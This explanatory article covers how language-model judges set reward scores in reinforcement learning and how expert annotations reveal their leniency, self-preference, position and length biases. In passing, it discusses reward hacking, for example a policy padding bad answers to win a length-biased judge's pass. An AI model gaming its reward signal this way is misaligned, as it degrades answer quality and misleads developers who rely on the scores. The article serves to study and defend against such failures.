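# Checking a language model's reward scores against expert annotations

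## How a language model comes to set the reward, and where experts check it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a question, the answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A short program can score a sum by comparing it with the right answer, or score a piece of code by running tests. Medical advice, legal reasoning and answers to most of what people ask chatbots can't be checked as easily, so developers often use a second language model to score them. They give a general-purpose model a prompt that explains how to score, and it grades thousands of answers.

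This second model is the *judge*, and the model in training is the *policy*. The number the judge gives each answer is the *reward score*, which training tries to raise. The policy learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, so if the judge rates bad medical answers as good, the policy learns to write bad medical answers while the reward score keeps rising. One safeguard is to have experts grade some of the same answers and check how closely their grades agree with the judge's.

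### The training loop

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical loop. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from OpenAI. The policy wrote 16 answers to each medical or scientific question. The answers differ because a language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of probabilities. The judge scored all 16, and the algorithm then changed the policy's probabilities slightly in favour of the answers that scored well. The loop repeated with new questions for 300 steps.

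"Scored well" needs a point of comparison. The algorithm in this loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. The usual method before it needed an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the average of its own group:

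advantage = (reward score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to one question score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The algorithm makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a sound sentence in a poor answer also becomes less probable. To prevent abrupt changes, the algorithm caps how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

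If the judge scores every answer 0.2 too high, the average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. The judge's errors therefore affect training only when they differ between answers to the same question. Because of the division in the formula, slight preferences can affect training as much as clear ones. Four answers scoring 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 get exactly the advantages worked out above, although the judge barely distinguished between them.

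When all the scores in a group are equal, they do not change the policy. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the policy has a one-in-ten chance of passing under a pass-or-fail reward, a group of eight answers contains only failures 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). They were training a small model to rewrite search queries at Vanguard, an investment company, and found that scores differed within 44% of groups when the reward had several graded parts, against 6.5% for pass-or-fail. This is a good reason to want finely graded scores, but they require the judge to make distinctions that are harder to get right.

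### From human votes to rubric scores

The judge took over this job gradually. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, people supplied the preferences. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the first model to get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model is a separate network. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give that answer the higher score. It then scores new answers in their place. So even in RLHF nobody reads the answers as training produces them, but the scores are based on human choices, typically tens of thousands of them.

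In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model, instead of people, decide which of two answers was less harmful, following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They trained a reward model on 182,831 comparisons by the language model and 135,296 by people.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) then used an off-the-shelf model instead of people for all the preference labels and compared the result with ordinary RLHF. On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels 71% of the time and the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time, each against a baseline trained on neither. Chance could easily explain the difference. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. Any careful reader can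 judge such summaries, though, so the result is weak evidence about answers that only a physician can assess.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote early on, and it becomes less accurate as the policy changes. They instead had the off-the-shelf, general-purpose model set the reward directly, prompting it to score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This worked as well as using a reward model, or better.

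A single number for overall quality is coarse, so the next step was to score separate criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this move towards explicit lists of criteria, the most detailed of which use yes-or-no questions. A *rubric* is such a list with a weight for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to set the reward. They had one language model write 7 to 20 criteria for every question, working from a reference answer, and another model apply them.

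Their best variant beat policies trained on plain 1-to-10 scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward in training and graded the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from answers that happen to suit GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, the gain was up to 7%.

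### What the judge reads

*Pointwise* scoring means scoring one answer by itself. Condensed, the plain prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used as a baseline comes to this:

> Here are a user's question and an answer to it. Rate the overall quality of the answer from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). Return only the rating.

*Pairwise* scoring means choosing the better of two. The format in Bai and colleagues runs roughly as follows, with one of their principles filled in:

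> Consider this conversation. [conversation] Which of the two replies is less harmful? Choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be likelier to say. Options: (A) [first reply] (B) [second reply] The answer is:

The researchers then take the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token, which gives a graded preference instead of a single choice. Pairwise judgments are usually used to train a reward model, while a pointwise score can be used directly as the reward.

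With a rubric the judge has more to read and less to decide at once:

> Here are a question, an answer and a list of criteria. For each criterion, state whether the answer meets it. Return "met" or "not met" for every item.

One question in the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (far too much acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table lists the criteria and their weights, along with the marks for an invented answer that applies the formula correctly and then recommends all 780 mEq.

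| Criterion | Weight | Answer recommending 780 mEq |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | not met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | not met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 3 | not met |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | met |
| Uses the patient's own figures | 3 | met |
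| Pitfall: gives the full dose with no warning of the risk | −1 | applies |

To turn the marks into a reward score, Gunjal and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the sum of all the weights:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. This works as long as the weights are positive, and for training they reworded each pitfall as something to avoid and gave it a positive weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative weights. There, an answer that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of that fault's weight, and the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

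The dangerous answer gets 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 points out of 23 under the second formula, or 0.43. GRPO will still make this low-scoring answer more probable if the others in its group do worse. The fourth criterion is also easy to misjudge, because the answer includes the calculation and lacks only the safer dose. If the judge wrongly marked that criterion as met, the reward would rise by 0.13, to 13 out of 23, or 0.57.

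Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This trained somewhat better policies than the weighted sum did, but nobody can trace a low score to the criterion behind it.

### Why developers use a judge at all

The obvious reason to have a language model set the reward is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. Lee and colleagues had earlier estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for a model's. The training run in *Rubrics as Rewards* took 300 steps with at least 96 answers in each, so it needed at least 28,800 reward scores. At Lambert's prices, those would cost about $29,000 to $290,000 from people and less than $290 from a model. This is a rough estimate, and physicians would probably cost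 more.

Time may matter even more than money. The policy writes its answers during training, so human graders would have to finish each of 300 batches before the policy could write the next. When developers change their minds about what a good answer is, they can edit a prompt in an afternoon, whereas RLHF would need new labels.

The third reason is that many tasks have no answer key, so a judge, a reward model or a person has to score the answers. A strong judge costs much more to run than a weak one, which Mahmoud and colleagues say is partly why cheap judges remain common. They also point out that a rubric score is still a stand-in for quality, and a policy can learn to raise it without writing better answers (reward hacking).

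### Where the experts come in

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has much noise and little bias, while data from models has little noise and much bias. If that is right, a model judge can score consistently and still make the same error thousands of times. Rerunning it would not reveal the error, so its scores need to be compared with an outside source.

In *cross-verification*, experts blindly label a sample of the answers that the judge scores, and the developer compares their labels with the judge's scores. An *expert label* is a verdict by a person qualified in the answer's subject. The answers that have both a judge's score and an expert label form the *calibration set*. If the experts and the judge graded different answers, a difference between the labels and the scores might only reflect easier or harder answers. The experts don't see the judge's scores because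 someone who has just seen a 9 out of 10 is likely to look for reasons to agree with it.

*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing in China, compared three candidate judge models with three legal experts. The experts independently rated the policy's work on 200 random cases from 1 to 10, and the models rated the same cases under the same instructions. GPT-4o agreed with the experts least. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B agreed most, and the researchers made it their judge. They suspect that GPT-4o had seen less Chinese legal text.

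Papers differ in what they hide from human raters. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the raters saw neither each other's labels nor the judge's, and worked from exactly the same prompt as the judge. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three people rated 150 answers without knowing the judge's score, which model had written the answer, or how far that model had been trained. The three were the paper's own authors, so their labels are careful but perhaps not expert in the strict sense.

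The check can also come before training. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 query rewrites and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into a rubric. Before using the judge to set a reward, they confirmed that its rubric scores ranked good rewrites above weak ones. The labels for this test came from the same sample that had shaped the rubric, so it was an easier test than fresh rewrites would have been.

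In an invented example, a developer is training a policy to answer medical questions and samples 200 of its answers. Experts, who do not see the judge's verdicts, pass 120 and fail 80. The judge passes 108 of the 120 answers that the experts passed and 24 of the 80 that they failed.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Experts fail | 24 | 56 | 80 |
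| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The judge and the experts disagree about 36 answers. In 24 of those cases the judge passed an answer that the experts had failed.

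## Systematic bias and random error in a model's scores

The harm from those 36 disagreements depends on which answers the judge got wrong, which the table of totals doesn't show. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. But if the 24 bad answers the judge passed share a feature, such as their length, the policy can learn to produce more answers with that feature.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

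score = true quality + bias + noise

*Random error* in a model's scores is noise that, among answers of equal true quality, is unrelated to any feature of the answer. *Systematic bias* is error that has a consistent direction or depends on some feature of the answer. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so evaluators use expert labels in its place, though these also contain errors.

Bias comes in three kinds, and a longer formula keeps them apart:

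s = a + bq + cf + e

Here *q* is true quality and *e* is noise that averages zero. The constant *a* is an offset, positive for a lenient judge and negative for a harsh one. The slope *b* is 1 for a judge that uses the whole scale and less than 1 for a judge that scores good and bad answers too close together. For the last kind of bias, *f* is 1 if the answer has a particular feature (for example, it is long, came first or was written by the judge) and 0 if not, and *c* is the number of points the judge adds for that feature.

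If two answers deserve scores of 4 and 8 out of 10, an offset of 1 changes the scores to 5 and 9, and a compressed scale with a = 3 and b = 0.5 changes them to 5 and 7. Both keep the answers in the right order. But if only the worse answer is long, a judge that adds 5 points for length gives it a 9 and ranks it above the better one.

A constant offset doesn't change GRPO's advantages, as the previous section showed, and neither does uniform compression. But if the judge has halved the real differences between answers, the same amount of noise is twice as large relative to those differences. A bias that depends on a feature of the answer, such as its length, does change the advantages. Suppose the scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for the four answers were correct, and the judge adds 0.3 to the worst answer because it is long. That answer's advantage rises from −1.34 to −0.51, while the advantage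 of the better answer at 0.5 falls from −0.45 to −1.18.

### Leniency

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, a study of merchant risk by Wang, Wang and colleagues at Visa (2026), the models' scores differed from the experts' almost entirely by a constant offset. Five models each described what makes some types of merchant riskier than others for a payment network. Each model then scored all five texts, including its own, ten times on a five-part rubric. Twenty-six payment professionals scored the same texts on the same rubric without knowing which model had written which. On average, the models scored the texts 0.46 points higher than the professionals did on a ten-point scale.

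The table gives the scores for each text when the judges knew who wrote it. The third column is calculated from the differences the researchers published.

| Author of the text | Score it gave itself | Average of the other four judges | Average of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 |
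| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 |

GPT-5.1 gave its own text almost exactly the score the experts gave it, 8.81. Its score was 0.33 below the other judges' average because those judges were lenient, not because GPT-5.1 scored its own text too low. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored its own text lower than the other judges did, by 0.31, but still 0.20 higher than the experts did.

The other judges' averages are higher than the experts' for every text, by 0.32 to 0.58, but rank the five texts in the same order as the experts do. This leniency would do little harm in GRPO, but it would mislead anyone who uses a fixed pass mark or reports the average score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, scored itself 1.14 higher than the experts did. The other judges shared 0.37 of that excess, and the remaining 0.77 was Gemini's own.

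The researchers' main measure of bias was each judge's distance from the average of the others. These distances always sum to zero for a given text, so five equally lenient judges would all appear unbiased. Only the comparison with the experts revealed the bias that the judges shared. The study used only five texts, and GPT-5.1's near-perfect match is partly luck, because even with 26 experts, the average for its text has a standard error of about 0.13.

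### A compressed scale

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested judges on proofs. Eleven models from early 2025 each tried the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Four graders with national-team or team-selection experience marked the proofs, two to a problem. The best four models averaged 10.0 points out of 42, and the other seven averaged 1.5.

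The researchers then gave the same proofs to three judges, along with the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of correct marking. OpenAI's o3-mini gave the better group an average of 19.9 and the worse group 18.1. Its scores were far too high, and the gap between the groups was less than 2 points instead of 8.5. Claude 3.7 did somewhat better, with averages of 19.9 and 16.2. Subtracting a constant from o3-mini's scores would correct their average, but they would still be nearly useless for telling a good proof from a bad one.

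The third judge, o4-mini, came much closer to the humans, at 13.7 and 7.0. But its errors had a pattern, so those figures alone don't justify choosing it to set a reward.

### Bias that depends on a feature

The judge o4-mini overrated the four OpenAI models by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven models by 2.8. It gave 12.8 points to o1-pro and 2.0 to Claude 3.7, while the human graders gave them 1.2 and 1.5. Petrov and colleagues report a bias of 41.3% more points for OpenAI's solutions, but their main text and appendix define that figure differently, so the raw scores are a better guide.

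A preference for models from the same company may not explain this bias, because o3-mini comes from that company too and showed no such bias in the researchers' test. The human graders noted that o3-mini and o1-pro presented their solutions unusually clearly, so o4-mini may have been rewarding clear presentation of wrong proofs. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right, and the remedies differ, since hiding the author's name would not change how clearly a proof is presented.

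In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) collected 360 feedback messages to students who had tried to explain a piece of code in plain English. OpenAI's o1 wrote 90 of the messages, and nine teaching assistants wrote the rest. Three of the researchers rated every message on five criteria without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and o1 rated them all with the same rubric.

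The human raters gave o1's feedback an average of 8.50 out of 10, and only two of the nine assistants did better. As a judge, o1 scored its own messages even higher than the humans did and the assistants' messages lower. No single constant can correct both errors, because lowering all the scores to fix the first makes the second worse.

Authorship doesn't explain all the disagreement between o1 and the human raters either. The human raters gave the best assistant 9.63 and another assistant 7.03, while o1 rated the two about equally. Both assistants were people, so self-preference can't be the reason. The study is limited because the human raters, unlike o1, had helped write the rubric and practised on it together, and because the feedback dates from late 2024.

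Researchers have known about such biases since they began using language models as judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions for comparing chatbots, and used a language model to judge the answers. They reported high agreement between the model's judgments and people's, but also three biases that shaped later research: judges favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves.

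Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Each test changes something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and counts how many verdicts change. A judge may also change its verdict when it gets the same prompt again, so they subtract those changes. If swapping the answers changes 15% of verdicts and resending the prompt changes 9%, they count the remaining 6% as bias.

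Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance and 21% of GPT-4o's, but at most 6% for any 2026 judge. The length bias has reversed since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rewarded padding. All five newer judges penalized good answers that the researchers had padded. They also penalized good answers with an emotional tone or an added citation, about as strongly as the older judges did, although the prompt told them what to judge. Some of these penalties may be justified, since the citations were fake and padding may make an answer worse.

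*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) likewise found almost no correlation between length and verdict in 21 judges. This does not by itself show that the judges are free of length bias, because bias is error relative to true quality. If the longer answer is often better, an accurate judge should favour length somewhat.

### Two judges with the same error rate

In the invented example, the totals don't show whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. The experts failed 80 of the 200 medical answers, and the judge passed 24 of those 80. Suppose 40 of the 80 were long and 40 were short. The same table could have come from Judge R, a judge that wrongly passed 12 long and 12 short answers, or from Judge S, one that wrongly passed 24 long answers and no short ones.

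| | Judge R passes | Judge S passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 long answers that the experts failed | 12 (30%) | 24 (60%) |
| 40 short answers that the experts failed | 12 (30%) | 0 |
| All 80 failed answers | 24 (30%) | 24 (30%) |

Both also fail 12 of the 120 good answers, so each agrees with the experts on 164 of 200 answers. Every statistic that uses only the totals is the same for both.

The two judges are very different as sources of reward. A policy trained with judge R gains nothing by lengthening a bad answer, while with judge S doing so raises the answer's chance of passing from zero to 60%. Judge S is the better judge of short answers, since it never passes a bad one, so a developer who limits answers to a few sentences might reasonably prefer it.

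The developer can see the difference by sorting the failed answers in the expert labels by length, but only if they think to check length. If they had sorted by medical specialty instead, and long answers were equally common in each specialty, judge S would have looked just like judge R. For the same reason, R's errors could be spread evenly over long and short answers and still not be random. They might cluster on answers with a confident tone, and nobody recorded tone.

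### What repetition removes

Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict is cheap and needs no experts. Suppose judge R has a 30% chance of passing any bad answer on each run, while judge S has a 60% chance of passing a long bad answer and never passes a short one. Taking the majority verdict changes the expected number of false passes as follows.

| Runs per answer | Judge R | Judge S |
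|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 13 | 27 |
| 15 | 4 | 31 |

The majority vote works well for judge R but makes things worse for judge S, because it turns a 60% tendency into a near-certainty. Averaging numerical scores would at least leave the bias unchanged.

The calculation also makes judge R look better than it should, because it assumes that each run is independent. A judge may misread a particular answer the same way every time, and repeated runs won't remove such errors even if they vary randomly from answer to answer. Norman and colleagues found that real judges gave consistent verdicts at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic. Average test–retest reliability on MT-Bench was 0.94, where 1 means identical verdicts.

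Two models in the same experiment were highly reliable but consistently favoured one answer position, so choosing a judge for its consistency alone would not have ruled them out. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 but the strongest position bias of all, choosing its favoured position about 69% of the time even though each answer appeared in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose its favoured position about 63% of the time.

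In the merchant study, random error was small compared with the judges' leniency. When GPT-5.1 scored Claude's text ten times, the standard deviation was 0.12, about a quarter of the judges' average distance from the experts. Averaging more runs would have reduced the random error but not the leniency.

A developer can correct for position bias by scoring the two answers in both orders and averaging the results. This works because the order of the answers has nothing to do with their quality. Length bias can't be corrected the same way, because shortening an answer may also change its quality.

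### Where the biases come from

One proposed cause of systematic bias is the judge's own training. Most general-purpose models have had preference training such as RLHF. If hurried raters choose answers that read smoothly and look thorough, the model learns to write that way and perhaps to give such answers higher scores. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reward models favour longer answers.

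The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the companies don't publish their training data. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) comes closest to testing it with *WritingPreferenceBench*, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts. The set excludes texts with factual or grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length, and includes only pairs where at least two of three trained annotators agreed on the better text. Standard reward models, which reach about 95% on tests with objective errors, chose the better text 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the view that preference training mostly teaches models to spot errors and surface qualities, but it does not show where a preference for length comes from. The reversal between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 judges suggests that such preferences are not a fixed property of language models.

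A second proposed cause is familiarity. A model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and these probabilities are mostly high for text like its own. If judges rate predictable text more highly, they will favour their own writing, even without recognizing it, and the writing of models with similar training. Chen and colleagues suggest this is why o1 overrated its own feedback.

Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain why judges favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' treatment of their own and others' answers when both were about equally predictable to the judge. In the most predictable quarter, the favouritism ratio, where 1 means no favouritism, was still 1.48 for coding answers but only 1.03 for HealthBench's medical conversations. The coding ratio was higher (1.88) for answers that the judge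 recognized as its own. In the merchant study, hiding the authors' names reduced the models' bias about their own texts by a quarter on average and never changed its direction.

A model may also seem to favour its own answers because it makes the same mistake when grading as when answering. If it gets a hard question wrong, it will usually mark its wrong answer as correct, but it might do the same for that answer from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

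The third cause, and the one with the best evidence, is that the scoring model doesn't know the answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, which took roughly an hour per question. They added 40 corrected maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. For the finance questions, the annotators were the same professionals. Annotators were told to mark an answer wrong if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

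Five of the models then served as judges. The researchers used the human marks to separate the questions each judge could answer itself from those it could not, and compared the judge's agreement with the experts on the two groups. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The results below are for GPT-4o when asked to pick the correct one of two answers.

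| What GPT-4o had to refer to | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference improved its grading where that answer was right and worsened it where the answer was wrong. Giving it an expert's answer nearly closed the gap between the two cases. For another judge, Phi-4, an expert's answer raised agreement on the questions it could not answer from −0.08, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.75. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with expert references than GPT-4o could without them. These verdicts were already majority votes over five runs in each answer order, so repeating the runs and swapping the order had not been enough to correct the judges' errors.

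An expert's reference answer helped mainly because it was correct. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers that people had confirmed, a difference within the margin of error. They reached 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. Checking a model's answer may therefore be enough, and it usually takes less time than writing one. The check is necessary because 15 of the 40 reference answers that MT-Bench had taken from GPT-4 were wrong or badly reasoned.

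This sort of ignorance produces a bias that depends on whether an answer agrees with the judge's own mistake. In the acidosis question from the previous section, a judge that treats giving the whole calculated dose at once as correct would pass every answer that recommends 780 mEq and fail the careful ones. Policies often come from the same few families as their judges, so they may well make the same mistake.

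### Would a stronger judge need no check?

Judges improve every few months, so it is natural to ask whether expert checks are a temporary need. The argument that they are runs roughly like this:

1. Judges make errors because they lack knowledge or reasoning ability.
2. Stronger models have more of both.
3. A strong enough judge will therefore make few errors, and those few will be too small or too scattered to mislead training.
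4. Such a judge needs no expert check.

The claim that models are becoming more able is true. Norman and colleagues tested three generations of OpenAI models on JudgeBench, where the better answer is objectively correct. Kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. They switched off the models' reasoning, so the newer ones could probably do better. *No Free Labels* implies that such gains carry over directly, since a judge that can answer more questions can grade more answers. A current model may not need a reference answer for finance questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer.

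A lack of ability may not explain every error. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, the same three OpenAI models scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. People often disagree about which answer is better, so perhaps no judge could score much higher. Disagreement is a less likely explanation for errors on the creative writing pairs, because most annotators agreed on each pair. Fourteen general-purpose judges averaged 53.9% on these pairs, and models that reason before answering, such as o3, did no better than the others. A reward model with only 7 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses, reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so the preferences were learnable and the larger judges' errors weren't due to a lack of size.

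The bias tests support the same conclusion. Position bias almost disappeared between 2024 and 2026. But averaged over all twelve tests, the 2026 judges erred on 8.6% to 11.3% of prompts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o. Greater ability removed some biases, while others stayed or reversed.

The weakest step is the claim that the remaining errors will be random. Judges from different companies make overlapping mistakes, so using several of them, as developers often do, does not ensure this. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in an emotional tone, the choice of prompt explained 90% of the variation in which verdicts flipped. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. Either the models share a weakness or those rewrites made the answers worse, and the researchers point out that only human judgments of the same items could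 tell the two apart. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that judges favour models that behave like them, even when the judges did not write the answer. All five judges in the merchant study were lenient on average, so comparing their scores with one another could not have revealed the leniency.

A company training a small model can use a much stronger model as the judge, but a company training the best model in the world has no stronger model to use. The questions most useful for training are those the policy sometimes gets wrong, and a judge of similar ability will get many of them wrong too.

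The argument does justify moving some expert checks. If a judge's errors come from gaps in knowledge and it now answers nearly every question correctly, experts' time is better spent on matters of preference and the hardest questions. But a developer can only learn that a judge has reached this point by comparing it with something other than another model. As judges improve, experts will be the ones who are wrong in a larger share of the disagreements.

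## What makes an expert's label a standard to check against

When a judge and an expert disagree, the judge is wrong only if the expert's label is the better evidence. How good that evidence is depends on whether the label records a fact, a professional norm or a preference. In the acidosis question, a physician fails the answer that recommends all 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate at once. The physician knows as a fact that correcting severe acidosis too fast is dangerous. Starting with about 150 mEq over four hours is a professional norm. It rests on facts, but another careful physician might start with a somewhat different dose. Whether the answer should show the calculation or simply state the dose is a preference.

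If a label states a fact, one qualified person who looks it up may be enough, and if two experts disagree, at least one is wrong. A label that applies a professional norm is evidence of what the profession accepts, so a developer needs several experts or a written guideline, and the right label can change when the guideline does. A label that expresses a preference is evidence about the person who holds it. In medicine, a patient's preference may matter as much as a physician's. Asking more people gives a more accurate estimate of how preferences are divided, but it doesn't produce a correct answer.

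A pass-or-fail label combines all of these criteria into one judgment. Among the 80 medical answers that the experts failed in the invented table, some might recommend dangerous doses and others might only be brusque. To tell them apart, a developer has to ask the experts for reasons or for a separate mark on each criterion.

Judges do better on some criteria than on others. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, review studies of judges in healthcare, including one by Diekmann and colleagues in which three experts labelled each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Five open-weight models judged the same answers. On average, the models matched the experts' median label 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, 70% on how much harm it could do and 49% on empathy. Serious faults were rare, so a judge that approved everything would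 also have scored well on consensus, but the models also caught almost all of 35 wrong answers that the researchers had planted. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, recommends checking a judge on each criterion separately. It cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

### Experts, crowd workers and authors

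Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and usually have no training in the subject, are a cheaper source of labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers had rated on qualities such as coherence and relevance. An open-weight judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rated the same summaries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the quality, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'.

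Each crowd worker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, so a developer who checked only whether the labellers agreed with each other would have found nothing wrong. But the ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with which of 16 systems had written the summary, so the workers may have been rating the article more than the summary. Such labels would be little use for checking a GRPO reward, which depends on differences between answers to the same question.

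The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge's weakness doesn't explain the gap. Narayanan concludes only that a figure for agreement with humans means little until we know which humans, not that the experts were right. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found the same pattern with two other judges on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency both the judges and the crowd disagreed with the experts.

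Some researchers label their own data, and they may be experts in the subject. *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of legal decisions whose authors included the legal professionals who labelled it. But researchers who label their own data know what result they hope for, and they have often written the rubric too, as had the three people who rated o1's feedback to students. Their labels can show whether a model judge applies the rubric as its writers meant it, but they are weaker evidence that anyone outside the project would accept the rubric.

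### Where a judge and the experts disagreed

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of experts and lay people. They wrote 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each one. Ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people for each field then chose the better answer overall. GPT-4 judged the answers once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert in the field.

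| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge acting as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with experts, and more often than the experts agreed with each other. The expert prompt moved it four points closer to the experts, which is one question in 25 and could easily be chance. The gap of 16 to 20 points between lay people and experts is statistically significant by the researchers' test, but it also rests on only 25 questions per field.

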